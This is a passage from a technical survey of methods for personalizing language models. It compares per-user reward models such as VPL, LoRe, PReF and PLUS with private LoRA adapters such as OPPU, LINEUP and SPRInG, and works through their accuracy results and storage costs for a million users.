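The larger burden is the extra text the model must process with every request. Ten such records turn a 50-word question into a 2,050-word prompt, while a P-RLHF vector takes the space of about ten words. In 2023, models often could not read a prompt that long. *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) used a model that could read only 512 tokens, and combined retrieved records with a summary of the user. Current models can read far longer histories, but more text also brings more irrelevant matches, which can make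 answers worse as well as slower.

Cold start remains a problem. LaMP's "new user" setting provides limited evidence about it, because the users are absent from the training data but still have past records, while someone who opens an assistant for the first time has none. In AlignX's test with two interactions, which comes closer to this situation, the history was barely better than no information.

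## Reward models that adapt to each user, 2024 to 2025

When a system puts a user's past choices in the prompt, one model has to work out what they imply and also write a suitable answer. A steerable reward model does only the judging, giving answer y to prompt x a score r_u(x, y) for user u. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to each person separately:

P(u prefers A to B) = σ(r_u(x, A) − r_u(x, B))

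*Reward Model Perspectives* found that adding a description of a group to an existing reward model's input has almost no effect, so developers have to train the reward model to use information about the user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found that a separate reward model for one person needs more than 500 of that person's comparisons to perform well. Other designs need only a handful, because most of the model is learned from other people's choices.

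### A hidden vector inferred from choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) represents each user by a latent vector z. In its method, VPL, an encoder estimates z from a few of the user's choices, and a decoder scores answers based on z.

If there were only two kinds of user, the encoder would only need to apply Bayes' rule. Suppose that 60% of users like short answers and 40% like long ones, and that everyone picks the length they like 80% of the time. A new user has a 60% chance of liking short answers. If they choose a short answer, the chance rises to 86%, and a second short answer raises it to 96%. If the second choice is a long answer instead, the chance falls back to 60%.

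Real users don't come in known kinds, so VPL has to learn from data both how users can differ and how to place a person among them. Training repeats four steps:

1. A pretrained language model turns the prompts and answers that one user has compared into embeddings.
2. The encoder combines these into a probability distribution over z, with a wider spread when the choices leave more doubt.
3. The system draws one z from this distribution.
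4. The decoder uses z to score two other answers that the same user compared, and training adjusts both parts to make the user's actual choice more probable.

The quantity to maximize is the average, over users and their choices, of

ln σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) − KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution for this user, p is a fixed distribution representing users in general, and KL measures how far q departs from p. The second term keeps q close to p unless the user's choices provide enough evidence for a different distribution. Once a new user has made a few choices, the encoder can estimate their z without further training, whereas P-RLHF requires the developer to train a personal vector on each new user's data.

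Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users built from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates answers separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One type of user always chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. The researchers removed the pairs of answers on which both types agreed, so a single reward model could do no better than chance. Its accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 74.8% for VPL. With four types of user, the single model reached 53.5% and VPL 61.5%. VPL still beat the single model when a quarter of the choices given to the encoder were wrong. But the simulated users answered only two to eight questions from a small fixed list, and the researchers acknowledge that choices made in ordinary conversation would be a harder test.

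### Shared rewards, personal weights

Recommender systems often assume that people's ratings of thousands of films depend on a few underlying tastes, which each viewer has to a different degree. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply this idea to reward models:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

The embedding e(x, y) is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model produces for the prompt and answer. V is a table of numbers, shared by all users, that turns this list into B basic rewards. The vector w_u contains the user's B weights, which set how much each basic reward counts for them. B was chosen by testing values between 2 and 50.

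Suppose there are two basic rewards, brevity and warmth, and two possible answers to a worried parent's question. User 1 weights brevity at 0.8 and warmth at 0.2, and user 2 does the reverse.

| Answer | Brevity | Warmth | Score for user 1 | Score for user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two plain sentences | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| B: a longer, sympathetic reply | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

User 1's score for A is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. This is 1.4 higher than user 1's score for the alternative, so user 1 chooses A about 80% of the time. User 2 scores A 0.4 lower than the alternative and chooses it about 40% of the time.

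Training fits V and all the weights together, using choices labeled with the user who made them. For a new user, V stays fixed and the system fits only that user's B weights. In the example, this leaves one unknown number, because LoRe's weights must sum to one. The weights also can't be negative, so representing a user who dislikes warmth requires another basic reward in V that favors cooler answers.

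Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, uses the same kind of weighted sum but allows negative weights and penalizes large ones. Its basic rewards have no names, and they point out that the data cannot determine these rewards uniquely, because mixing them together and adjusting everyone's weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged. To interpret each dimension, the researchers used GPT-4 to suggest a label, such as "informal vs. formal", based on the answers that scored highest and lowest on it.

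To learn its basic rewards, PReF needs many people to judge the same pairs of answers. Most datasets, including PRISM, lack such shared judgments because participants hold separate conversations. For PReF, GPT-4o therefore played the part of PRISM's participants and supplied 50 judgments per pair.

### Choosing what to ask

A new user's patience is limited, so it matters which comparisons they see. Two answers that are equally brief and equally warm would reveal nothing about the weights in the example. PReF looks for the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given what it already knows. Let d be the list of differences between the two answers' basic rewards. The uncertainty of a question is proportional to

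√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), with H = cI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ, summed over the questions already asked

where p is the predicted probability that the user prefers the first answer, c is a constant and I is the identity matrix. H records how much the system has learned in each direction.

Suppose c is 1 and the first question compared two answers that differed by 2 in brevity and not at all in warmth. The user's reply raises the brevity entry of H from 1 to about 1.8 and leaves the warmth entry at 1. Another brevity question with a difference of 2 would score 2/√1.8 ≈ 1.5, while a warmth question with the same difference would score 2/√1 = 2, so PReF asks about warmth next. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

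The researchers then tried PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with a focus on science and engineering. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts with two answers apiece. PReF learned their weights from the first 15 choices, and the other 15 were the test, though the volunteers did not know this. Each test prompt came with GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a personalized revision of it, and the revision won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. (The paper's abstract mentions ten answers per user, but the volunteers gave fifteen.)

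This is one of the few results in which people judged answers written for them. Some volunteers chose the personalized version almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the basic rewards, learned from simulated users who differed in only seven traits such as formality and humor, missed what the indifferent volunteers cared about. The study did not compare the personalized revision with one chosen for somebody else, so some of the advantage may come from revisions that most people would have liked rather than from fitting the individual.

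PRISM's participants had also written instructions for how an assistant should behave. Answers that followed these instructions beat unpersonalized ones in 62% of comparisons, while PReF's answers won 77% after five choices per user. This suggests that choices can reveal more than people put into words. But a language model played the participants, both making the choices and judging the answers, so PReF may have partly learned that model's tendencies.

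### A summary trained to predict choices

A list of weights representing a user's preferences is hard for that user to check. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with a short written summary. In its method, PLUS, one language model summarizes a user's past conversations, and a reward model uses the summary to score answers.

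Nobody tells the summarizer what a good summary looks like. Its reward for a summary is

ln σ(r(chosen | summary) − r(rejected | summary))

where the two answers come from a comparison that the same user made. A summary that leads the reward model to give the user's actual choice a probability of 80% earns −0.22, and a useless one that leaves the probability at 50% earns −0.69. Reinforcement learning makes summaries that earn more become more likely. The reward model then trains on the new summaries, and the two models continue to take turns.

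One of the tests used Pets, an artificial dataset in which half the users want to read about cats and half about dogs. Before training, the summarizer described one cat lover as someone who likes short, factual information, which was true of the chosen answers but missed the user's preference for cats. After training, it wrote that the user wanted to know about cats and not dogs.

PLUS's reported gain in accuracy over an ordinary reward model ranges from 11% to 77%. The 77% gain was on the Pets dataset, where VPL and a reward model given the whole history both scored 100%. UltraFeedback's simulated users were harder to tell apart.

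| Held-out accuracy (%) | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 58.1 | 53.5 |
| VPL | 58.4 | 54.2 |
| Whole history in the input | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| PLUS | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| Told the user's true type | 69.1 | 70.6 |

With two types of user, PLUS did as well as a reward model given the answer in advance, and with four it made up about half the difference. VPL's earlier advantage nearly disappeared, probably because the users' past conversations now varied, so its encoder could no longer learn what each reply to a fixed set of questions implied. Training the summarizer helped more than using a larger one. With two types, GPT-4o's summaries and a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained to use them scored 59.3%, 10 points less than PLUS with a 3-billion-parameter summarizer and a reward model a sixth as large.

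Real people were much harder to predict. PLUS scored 62.9% on new conversations by PRISM participants whose earlier conversations were in the training data, compared with 59.8% for an ordinary reward model. All the personalized reward models did poorly on participants who were not in the training data.

The summaries can also go straight into another assistant's prompt. Nam and colleagues gave GPT-4o the summaries of 308 participants absent from training and had it answer two new prompts for each participant. No people judged the answers, but a reward model judged the personalized ones better than GPT-4o's ordinary ones 72% of the time. The researchers had trained this reward model to use the participants' survey responses about what they value in an assistant. Bose and colleagues warn that automated judges usually learn from pooled preferences and may undervalue minority tastes. Using the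 survey responses should reduce this problem, but it doesn't show whether the participants would have agreed with the reward model.

A second test used participants' actual choices. Adding the summary improved GPT-4o's predictions of these choices by 19.5%, but GPT-4.1's by only 2.9%, so the benefit may shrink as the assistant gets better. Like stored records, the summaries are readable. Nam and colleagues propose letting users edit them but did not test this.

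### What pooling users can save

LoRe and PReF fit a new user from a few choices because everyone shares the expensive part of the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, worked out how much data such sharing saves when users differ in more than a short list of weights. They give each user's reward model a low-rank adapter, a technique that developers can also use on the assistant itself. The adapter changes a large matrix of the model's weights by

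ΔΘ_u = B W_u

All users share B, which sets the directions in which the model can change, and each user has a private W_u. If the original matrix is d₁ × d₂, then B is d₁ × k and W_u is k × d₂, where k is small. (In LoRe, B is a number instead of a matrix.)

The theory estimates how many comparisons each of N users must supply to reach a given level of performance. This table shows the estimates without constants and logarithmic factors, along with their values for d₁ = d₂ = 4,096, k = 8 and N = 1,000.

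| What users share | Data needed per user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and all weights can change | d₁d₂ | 16.8 million |
| Nothing, but each has an adapter | k(d₁ + d₂) | 65,536 |
| One half of the adapter, B | k(d₁/N + d₂) | about 32,800 |
| Everything except k weights per user | k(d₁/N + 1) | about 41 |

These are relative sizes, not numbers of comparisons. Pooling spreads the data needed to learn B across all N users, so each user's share of it almost vanishes as N grows. The private part needs the same amount of data from each user however many others join. For a square matrix, sharing B can therefore at most halve the data each person must supply. The last row describes models like LoRe and shows why they can work with so few choices.

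Sharing also introduces an error that more data does not remove. The error is zero if the ideal changes for all users fit within the k shared directions. Otherwise, the model misses the part of each user's ideal change that falls outside them, and the average error grows with the diversity of users' preferences. The bound for an individual has another term for how badly the shared directions fit that person, so a user with unusual tastes can be served poorly even if the average error is low. LoRe and PReF have the same problem when none of the basic rewards reflects something a user cares about.

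Liu and colleagues tested the method on five people who had each compared thousands of summaries of Reddit posts. Trained on 5,373 comparisons per person, it predicted 74.65% of their other choices, compared with 73.25% for an earlier method that shared most of the reward model's layers. The gain is small, and few users of an assistant would supply that much data.

### From a score to an answer

A reward model writes nothing, so the system still has to turn its scores into an answer. The simplest way is best-of-N selection, in which the assistant drafts N answers and the user receives the one with the highest score:

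answer = the draft yᵢ with the highest r_u(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

If A and B from the earlier table are the drafts, user 1 gets A and user 2 gets B. This works even with a commercial model whose weights are secret, because it needs only finished texts. PReF used it with GPT-4o for the volunteers. But the assistant has to write N answers to deliver one, and it can't deliver a kind of answer it never drafts. If one draft in ten would suit a certain user, eight independent drafts include a suitable one 57% of the time, and sixteen include one 81% of the time. PReF improved the chances of a suitable draft by asking GPT-4o for revisions with randomly chosen traits, such as "formal" and "humorous", which made the drafts more varied than usual.

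The second approach steers the assistant while it writes. LoRe's form suits this well. A developer can train one assistant for each basic reward and combine their probabilities using the user's weights. With two basic rewards,

P_u(answer) ∝ P₁(answer)^w₁ × P₂(answer)^w₂

If the starting model is equally likely to give A and B, and training follows the earlier formula for the ideal solution with β = 1, the brevity assistant gives A 88% of the time and the warmth assistant 27%. Combining them with user 1's weights gives A a probability of 80%, and user 2's weights give 40%, matching how often each user chooses A. In practice the system combines the models' predictions one word at a time, which only approximates this result for whole answers. It also has to run every assistant for each word. Other methods use estimates of future reward to adjust a single model's word probabilities. Shenfeld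 and colleagues used one of these for their PRISM tests. All these methods need access to the model's probabilities, which best-of-N does not.

A developer can also train one assistant that takes the user's vector z as an input. The developer samples many values of z, has the assistant respond under each, and rewards each response according to r(x, y, z). This takes more work at the start, but afterwards each answer takes about as much compute as an ordinary one.

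Reward sizes can differ greatly between users. Someone who always makes the same choice can end up with huge gaps between the rewards for good and bad answers, and that person then influences training more than others do. Poddar and colleagues replace each raw reward with the answer's Borda count for that user alone, which always lies between 0 and 1. In simulations, this helped robots learn where a particular user wanted them to go or put an object. For language models, they tested only how well the rewards predicted choices and did not train an assistant on them.

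## A private adapter for each user, and the cost of a million users, 2024 to 2026

A steerable reward model can only rank or steer what the assistant already tends to write, whereas a low-rank adapter changes the assistant's weights. The most personal designs train one adapter for every user, which became practical because an adapter is a tiny fraction of the model's size.

### How a low-rank adapter works

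Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Each matrix W turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

output = (W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is a small number called the rank. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. With a rank of 1, A reduces the input to a single number, and B adds a fixed pattern to the output, scaled by that number. Training adjusts only A and B.

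The adapter for one matrix has (m + n)r numbers, or 65,536 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8. Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and a common setup adapts two matrices in each:

8 × (4,096 + 4,096) × 2 × 32 = 4,194,304

Each user's adapter has about 0.06% as many weights as the 7-billion-weight model. At two bytes per weight, the adapter takes up 8.4 megabytes and a full copy of the model takes up 14 gigabytes.

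Training an adapter also needs less memory. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, give a rule of thumb that ordinary training takes 16 gigabytes of GPU memory per billion weights, or 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. With LoRA, one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes is enough. A developer can add BA to W permanently so the adapter no longer slows the model down, but the merged model then suits only one user.

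### One adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced One PEFT Per User (OPPU) in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA. They first trained Llama-2-7B on other people's data to do each LaMP task, then froze it. Next, they trained a separate adapter on each test user's past inputs and outputs. Where the history had no such pairs, as with tweets, they trained the adapter to predict the next word of the user's own texts.

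In movie tagging, accuracy was 47.8% without personalization, 60.0% with an adapter, 62.2% with four retrieved records and 64.5% with both. Accuracy on citations rose in the same order, from 65.9% to 68.3%, 69.1% and 72.3%. For product ratings, adapters alone had an average error of 0.179 stars, compared with 0.214 for the best retrieval setting.

These results look much better for adapters than those of Salemi and Zamani, who found an average gain of 1% from adapters and 15% from retrieval. The choice of users probably explains much of the difference. Tan and colleagues tested the roughly 100 users with the longest histories in each task, who averaged between 56 and 960 records. Salemi and Zamani's users had fewer records, and in most tasks their adapters were more likely to help people with longer histories.

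Adapters also depend less on finding the right record than retrieval does. In one test, each user's history contained only the 100 records least similar to the request. Citation accuracy with one retrieved record fell to 62.6%, lower than without personalization, while accuracy with adapters stayed at 68.3%. An adapter can learn a habit that runs through a user's whole history, such as the preference for short answers that similarity search missed in the earlier example of the parent.

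### Assembling and generating adapters

Training an adapter from scratch for every user repeats a lot of work. Per-Pcs, a method from 2024, cuts existing users' adapters into pieces and assembles a new user's adapter from them without further training. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reran Per-Pcs alongside OPPU. Per-Pcs tagged movies with 50.3% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for OPPU, and each assembled adapter took 16.8 megabytes, twice the size of an OPPU adapter. A system could save space by storing only the list of pieces and reassembling the adapter when needed, but this would add work to each request.

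Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, went further and had one network write the adapters. A hypernetwork is a network whose output is another network's weights. Theirs, Profile-to-PEFT, works in four steps:

1. A language model summarizes the user's history, and a search program adds the records closest to the current request.
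2. An embedding model turns this text into a vector.
3. The system attaches a learned code for each layer and matrix that needs an adapter.
4. The hypernetwork turns each combination into the numbers of A and B for that place.

During training, the assistant uses the generated adapters to predict what users wrote next, and its errors are used to update the hypernetwork. Generating an adapter for a new user then takes only one pass through the trained hypernetwork, which the researchers found was 33 times faster than training an OPPU adapter. Results improved when the training users were more varied, but hardly changed when there were just more of them.

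On Qwen2.5-7B, adapters generated by a hypernetwork averaged 58.0% accuracy on three classification tasks, compared with 56.8% for OPPU and 57.5% for a prompt containing the user's whole history. The hypernetwork led OPPU by 5 points in movie tagging, but trailed by 6.5 points in sorting news articles and made larger errors on product ratings (0.383 stars against 0.281). Later teams reran both methods and got conflicting results. OPPU won five of six tasks in Sui and colleagues' tests, while Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, found the hypernetwork ahead on four of six.

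Generated and individually trained adapters may also be good at different things. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) tested both on Google's small Gemma models. On the paper's main score, generated adapters beat one adapter shared by all users for 70% to 87% of users, compared with 56% to 60% for trained adapters. On a second measure, trained adapters improved on the shared one for at least 99% of users, though by tiny margins, and generated adapters improved on it for 37% to 98%.

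### What users' adapters have in common

If a network can write a usable adapter for a stranger, much of what an adapter contains must be common to many people. Sui and colleagues measured how much. They trained OPPU adapters for two groups of users and looked for the output directions that the first group's adapters used most. They then calculated how much of the second group's adapters lay in those directions:

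share captured = ‖UUᵀD‖²/‖D‖²

Here D is the change that one user's adapter makes to a matrix, the columns of U are the shared directions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If a change has a component of length 4 inside the shared directions and one of length 3 outside them, the share inside them is 16/25, or 64%.

Using 32 directions out of a possible 4,096, the share was 54% to 68%, depending on the task, compared with 0.8% for random directions. The overlap is large, but because the measure squares lengths, a share of 64% still leaves a remainder 60% as long as the whole change. Some of the overlap probably comes from learning the same task rather than from shared tastes, since directions from random partitions of matching size also captured a substantial share, 14 to 21 points less than those from real users.

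Two further tests shaped the later design. In the first, the researchers slightly strengthened each of eight shared directions and recorded which ones helped with a given request. The rankings of the directions were more similar between two requests by the same user than between requests by different users, with correlations of 0.40 versus 0.06 for news articles and 0.15 versus 0.01 for movies. Yet most of the variation (61% for news articles and 83% for movies) was between requests by the same user, and a fixed adapter cannot adjust to it.

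In the second test, a correction inferred from a person's history also helped with that person's new requests, and it helped more than corrections inferred from other people's histories. Compressing the correction to eight numbers per layer kept about a third of this benefit.

### Eight numbers per user

The resulting method, LINEUP, keeps almost everything in a shared bank of 32 small adapters, each with a rank of 4. The system averages the user's history into a list of 256 numbers and uses it to score every adapter in the bank. It keeps the best 4 or 16, depending on the task, adjusts their scores to the current request, and mixes the top four:

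D = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + w₄F₄

The F's are the chosen adapters. Each weight w rises with its adapter's score, and the weights sum to one. Suppose two adapters are chosen, and they score 2 and 1 based on a user's history. Their weights are then 73% and 27%. If the request adds 2 to the second score, the weights swap. The same person can therefore get a different mixture for a technical abstract than for a popular one.

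The eight private numbers come in afterwards. At one to three layers in the middle of the model, LINEUP adds a correction to its internal state h:

new h = h + Vc

V is a table shared by all users, and c is the user's code of eight numbers. The system estimates c from the user's history, then refines it with ten training steps on the user's own examples. These steps keep everything else fixed and penalize moving c far from the first estimate.

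Sui and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7B. The unpersonalized model in this table was trained for each task, and retrieval added one record to the prompt.

| Task and measure | Unpersonalized | Retrieval | OPPU | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tagging, accuracy | 0.470 | 0.552 | 0.619 | 0.645 |
| News categories, accuracy | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.801 | 0.822 |
| Product ratings, error in stars | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
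| News headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

LINEUP came first on all six tasks, ahead of four other methods, and also beat retrieval and OPPU on three tasks with longer texts. The private code contributed little. Movie-tagging accuracy was 63.4% without a code, 63.9% with a guessed code, and 64.5% with a fitted one. Choosing the right shared adapters mattered far more, since choosing them at random lowered accuracy to 49.7%. Most of the personalization therefore comes from matching a user's history to patterns learned from other people, so a person whose habits resemble nobody else's would presumably gain less.

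The tests were small, with 49 to 101 target users per task, chosen for their long histories. Three of the tasks had only about 110 test requests. For product ratings, LINEUP's lead over OPPU totals about three stars over 112 reviews. The reported spread across three training runs doesn't include the uncertainty from testing so few people. The tests also used Llama-2-7B, which is more than three years old. Each task had its own bank, so nobody has shown that one bank can serve everything a person asks of an assistant.

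In a test with short histories, OPPU scored 0.215 on headlines when it had seen one article by the journalist and 0.216 when it had seen all of them, an average of 270. Without personalization, the score was 0.186. One article can hardly teach a model nearly as much about a journalist's style as 270 can, so most of this gain probably comes from something else. LINEUP showed the same pattern, scoring 0.219 and 0.222. The evidence of learning about the user was clearer on news categories, where LINEUP's accuracy rose from 80.6% with one record to 82.2% with all of them.

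### Users who change

An adapter reflects what a user was like when the developer trained it. In *SPRInG*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided the histories of 100 researchers into five periods and updated each person's adapter after every period. When they trained OPPU on all the history accumulated so far, its ROUGE-1 score for writing the researchers' abstracts fell from 0.319 to 0.282 over four periods, ending below the score of a model with no personalization. Training only on each period's new texts kept the score near 0.32. Product reviews showed no comparable decline.

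Their method, SPRInG, updates the adapter on only the most informative 30% of new texts. It scores each text by

score = −ln(p_adapter/p_base) + ln p_base

where p_base and p_adapter are the average probabilities per word that the model gives the text without and with the user's current adapter. The first term is high when the adapter has made the text less likely, a sign that the user has changed. The second is low for text that no model would expect, such as gibberish. If the base model gives a text 0.4 and the adapter 0.2, the score is −0.2. If the adapter gives it 0.6, the score falls to −1.3, because the adapter has already learned this habit. Gibberish that gets 0.01 from both scores −4.6.

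Over the four periods, adapters trained on the selected texts scored an average of 0.324 on abstracts, compared with 0.312 for those trained on a random 30% of the texts and 0.300 for those trained on all of them. Bringing retrieval back produced a larger gain, to 0.351. SPRInG keeps up to 50 texts that the adapter still predicts badly, searches them for each request, and averages the model's predictions with and without the retrieved texts, which takes two runs of the model for every word. The full method runs the model twice only when a stored text is similar enough to the request, which happened for 92% of abstracts and 41% of reviews.

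Cao and colleagues deal with change in a method called TAP-PER, which stores a vector for each user, much like P-RLHF. The vector takes the place of eight words in the prompt, so with 4,096 numbers per word it has 32,768 numbers. A second vector, computed afresh for every request, summarizes the user's past records and gives less weight to old ones:

adjusted relevance = relevance − λ_t ln(1 + time gap) − λ_o ln(1 + number of records since)

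The parameters λ_t and λ_o control how quickly records lose influence, and their values are learned during training. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP-PER tagged movies with 75.1% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for OPPU and at most 59.8% for retrieval. TAP-PER's accuracy fell to 71.4% when it ignored time and order. It also had the best or joint best score on every measure in six LaMP tasks. TAP-PER and LINEUP have not been compared directly, and the two teams used different base models.

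### Damage outside the user's data

Because an adapter is active for every answer, it can also affect answers unrelated to the user. Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, trained adapters on invented facts about 20 people, such as the name of someone's doctor, and measured how well the model predicted unrelated text. On a 1.2-billion-parameter base model, loss on that text rose from about 0.7 to 2.5 bits per byte. The adapters recalled 99% of the facts directly but answered only 7% of the questions that required reasoning from them.

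Larger models that had already learned to follow instructions did much better. In four of these, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, adapters improved answers to indirect questions on average and made them worse for at most 20% of users. The reported tripling comes from the small model with adapters of rank 64, eight times the rank of OPPU's. Ordinary preference adapters probably do less harm, but a developer would have to test each one on general tasks to confirm this, and a million adapters are too many to test thoroughly.

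Li's alternative requires an Engram model, which contains a large lookup table. The last few words of the text determine which rows the model reads. To store a fact, the system changes only the roughly 16 rows that the fact's wording selects, so text that selects other rows is unaffected. A shared adapter, trained on other people's data, lets the model reason from the stored facts. With both the edited table and the adapter, the model answered 41% of the indirect questions and recalled every fact when asked directly.

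However, the table matches wording, so a fact stored under one phrasing may not be found under another, and the model rarely chains two stored facts. Recall also worsens as facts accumulate, and at 1,000 facts per user the right answer comes first only 35% of the time. The method stores facts about a person, and Li did not test whether it can also capture how that person wants to be answered.

### Storage for a million users

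The next table compares the storage needs of ten systems, including at least one of each of the five main designs. Storage is calculated at two bytes per number and excludes the shared base model.

| System | Per user | A million users | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private copy of a 7B model | 14 GB | 14 PB | none |
| A 7B model for each of 60 groups | 1 byte | 1 MB | 840 GB |
| Group label in the prompt | 1 byte | 1 MB | none |
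| P-RLHF vector | 82 KB | 82 GB | small |
| TAP-PER vector | 66 KB | 66 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Stored text for retrieval | 21 KB to 0.8 MB | 21 GB to 0.8 TB | none |
| Reward weights (LoRe) | 4 to 100 bytes | 4 to 100 MB | under 1 MB, plus a reward model |
| OPPU adapter | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB | 13 MB |
| Engram rows, 100 facts | 88 KB | 88 GB | one adapter |
| LINEUP code | 16 bytes | 16 MB | 151 MB |

Most rows multiply the storage for one user by a million. An OPPU adapter has 4,194,304 numbers and takes 8.4 million bytes, so a million adapters take 8.4 terabytes. LINEUP's eight numbers take 16 bytes, LoRe's 2 to 50 reward weights take 4 to 100 bytes, and one byte is enough to tell 60 groups apart. The figures for stored text use the histories in Tan and colleagues' OPPU tests, at about four bytes per token. Movie taggers had 56 records per user of about 95 tokens each, or 21 kilobytes, and reviewers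 had 960 records per user of about 213 tokens each, or 0.8 megabytes. The earlier estimate of 3.2 terabytes assumed longer histories and included a search vector for every record.

Storing an adapter can therefore take more space than storing the user's history. The movie taggers' adapters were about 400 times as large as the texts that produced them, and the reviewers' were ten times as large. Profile-to-PEFT avoids storing an adapter for each user by generating them with a shared hypernetwork of 0.6 gigabytes. It can discard each adapter after use, but it needs the user's text to make the next one.

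The smallest figures also omit some of the data stored for each user. LINEUP needs the 256-number summary of each history to choose adapters, which raises the total from 16 to 528 bytes per user, or 0.5 gigabytes for a million users. TAP-PER needs a vector for every past record, and a cache of 100 to 1,000 records takes 0.8 to 8.2 megabytes per user. At 1,000 records each, a million users need 8.2 terabytes, almost as much as OPPU's adapters.

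Storage is a bigger problem for larger models. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* that a model with 200 billion parameters takes 200 gigabytes and a typical adapter for it about 1% of that, or 2 gigabytes. A million such adapters would take 2 petabytes. A million adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model take 8.4 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk, so storage is not the hardest problem at that size.

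### Training, loading and longer prompts

Training time grows with the number of users. At one minute of GPU time per user, training for a million users would take 1.9 years on one GPU, and Profile-to-PEFT's 33-fold speedup would reduce that to three weeks. TAP-PER takes roughly half as long per user as OPPU, and users without a trained vector can still get the part of its personalization that is computed from their records. Retrieval and group labels need no training per user.

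Servers must also get the right adapter to the GPU in time. An 80-gigabyte GPU holding a 14-gigabyte model has room for fewer than 8,000 OPPU adapters, even if it reserves no memory for conversations. Servers therefore keep most adapters in ordinary memory and load them onto the GPU on request.

Giving each user a different adapter also interferes with batching. A GPU is most efficient when it processes many requests together, because it can read the model's weights once for all of them. Early systems ran each adapter separately and lost this advantage. Punica and S-LoRA, two systems published in 2024, restored most of it by computing the shared part Wx for the whole batch and adding each user's B(Ax) in the same operation. S-LoRA also moved adapters in and out of GPU memory in small pieces, so one server could offer thousands. With 32 users in a batch, the GPU reads 14 gigabytes of shared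 weights and 0.27 gigabytes of OPPU adapters, an increase of 2%. The developer loses this advantage by merging each adapter into its own copy of the model.

Adapters of different sizes still slow one another down. When Jaiswal and colleagues served adapters of rank 8 and rank 128 from the same machine, the slowest 5% of rank-8 requests took at least 84% longer to return their first word than on a machine with only rank-8 adapters. Giving every user the same rank avoids this. But the researchers' data came from an unnamed company with just over a thousand adapters, where the five most popular handled more than 70% of requests for one model. A server can keep such popular adapters ready, but each personal adapter would get far fewer repeat requests, and none of these studies tested a million adapters.

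Retrieval has none of these problems, but it makes prompts longer. Tan and colleagues timed each method in their hypernetwork study, excluding the time to train OPPU's adapters. A request took 32 milliseconds without personalization, 36 with an OPPU adapter, 40 with a generated adapter, 45 with two retrieved records, and 462 with the user's whole history. Four of the product reviews above would add about 850 tokens to a prompt. If a million people each made ten such requests a day, the model would process 8.5 billion extra tokens daily.

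Group labels need the least private storage, followed by steerable reward models. But best-of-N selection with sixteen drafts per answer probably costs more than any other design.

The cheapest method therefore depends on how often people come back. Most of an adapter's cost comes before the first request, while retrieval adds a little to the cost of every request, so for someone who asks one question a month, an adapter may never save enough to cover its training. As with P-RLHF's vectors, the developer also has to retrain the adapters whenever it replaces the base model. To be able to retrain, it has to store every user's history in addition to the 8.4 terabytes of adapters.

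## How the methods compare on simulated and real users, 2025 to 2026

A private adapter or vector is worth storing only if it predicts something about its owner that a model of the average user misses. Earlier comparisons rarely settled this, because each team picked its own data and many simulated their users. Since 2025, researchers have run rival methods on shared data and have begun to test whether the personal part of a personalized model improves its predictions. It clearly does for simulated users, but the evidence on real people's choices conflicts, and the most direct test found no effect.

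### Real choosers and simulated ones

PRISM, which several of the earlier tests used, records how 1,500 people in 75 countries chose between answers and rated them from 0 to 100. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta that contains the choices of 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The paper also reports a separate survey of 15,000 people, and that number is often mistakenly given for the dataset.

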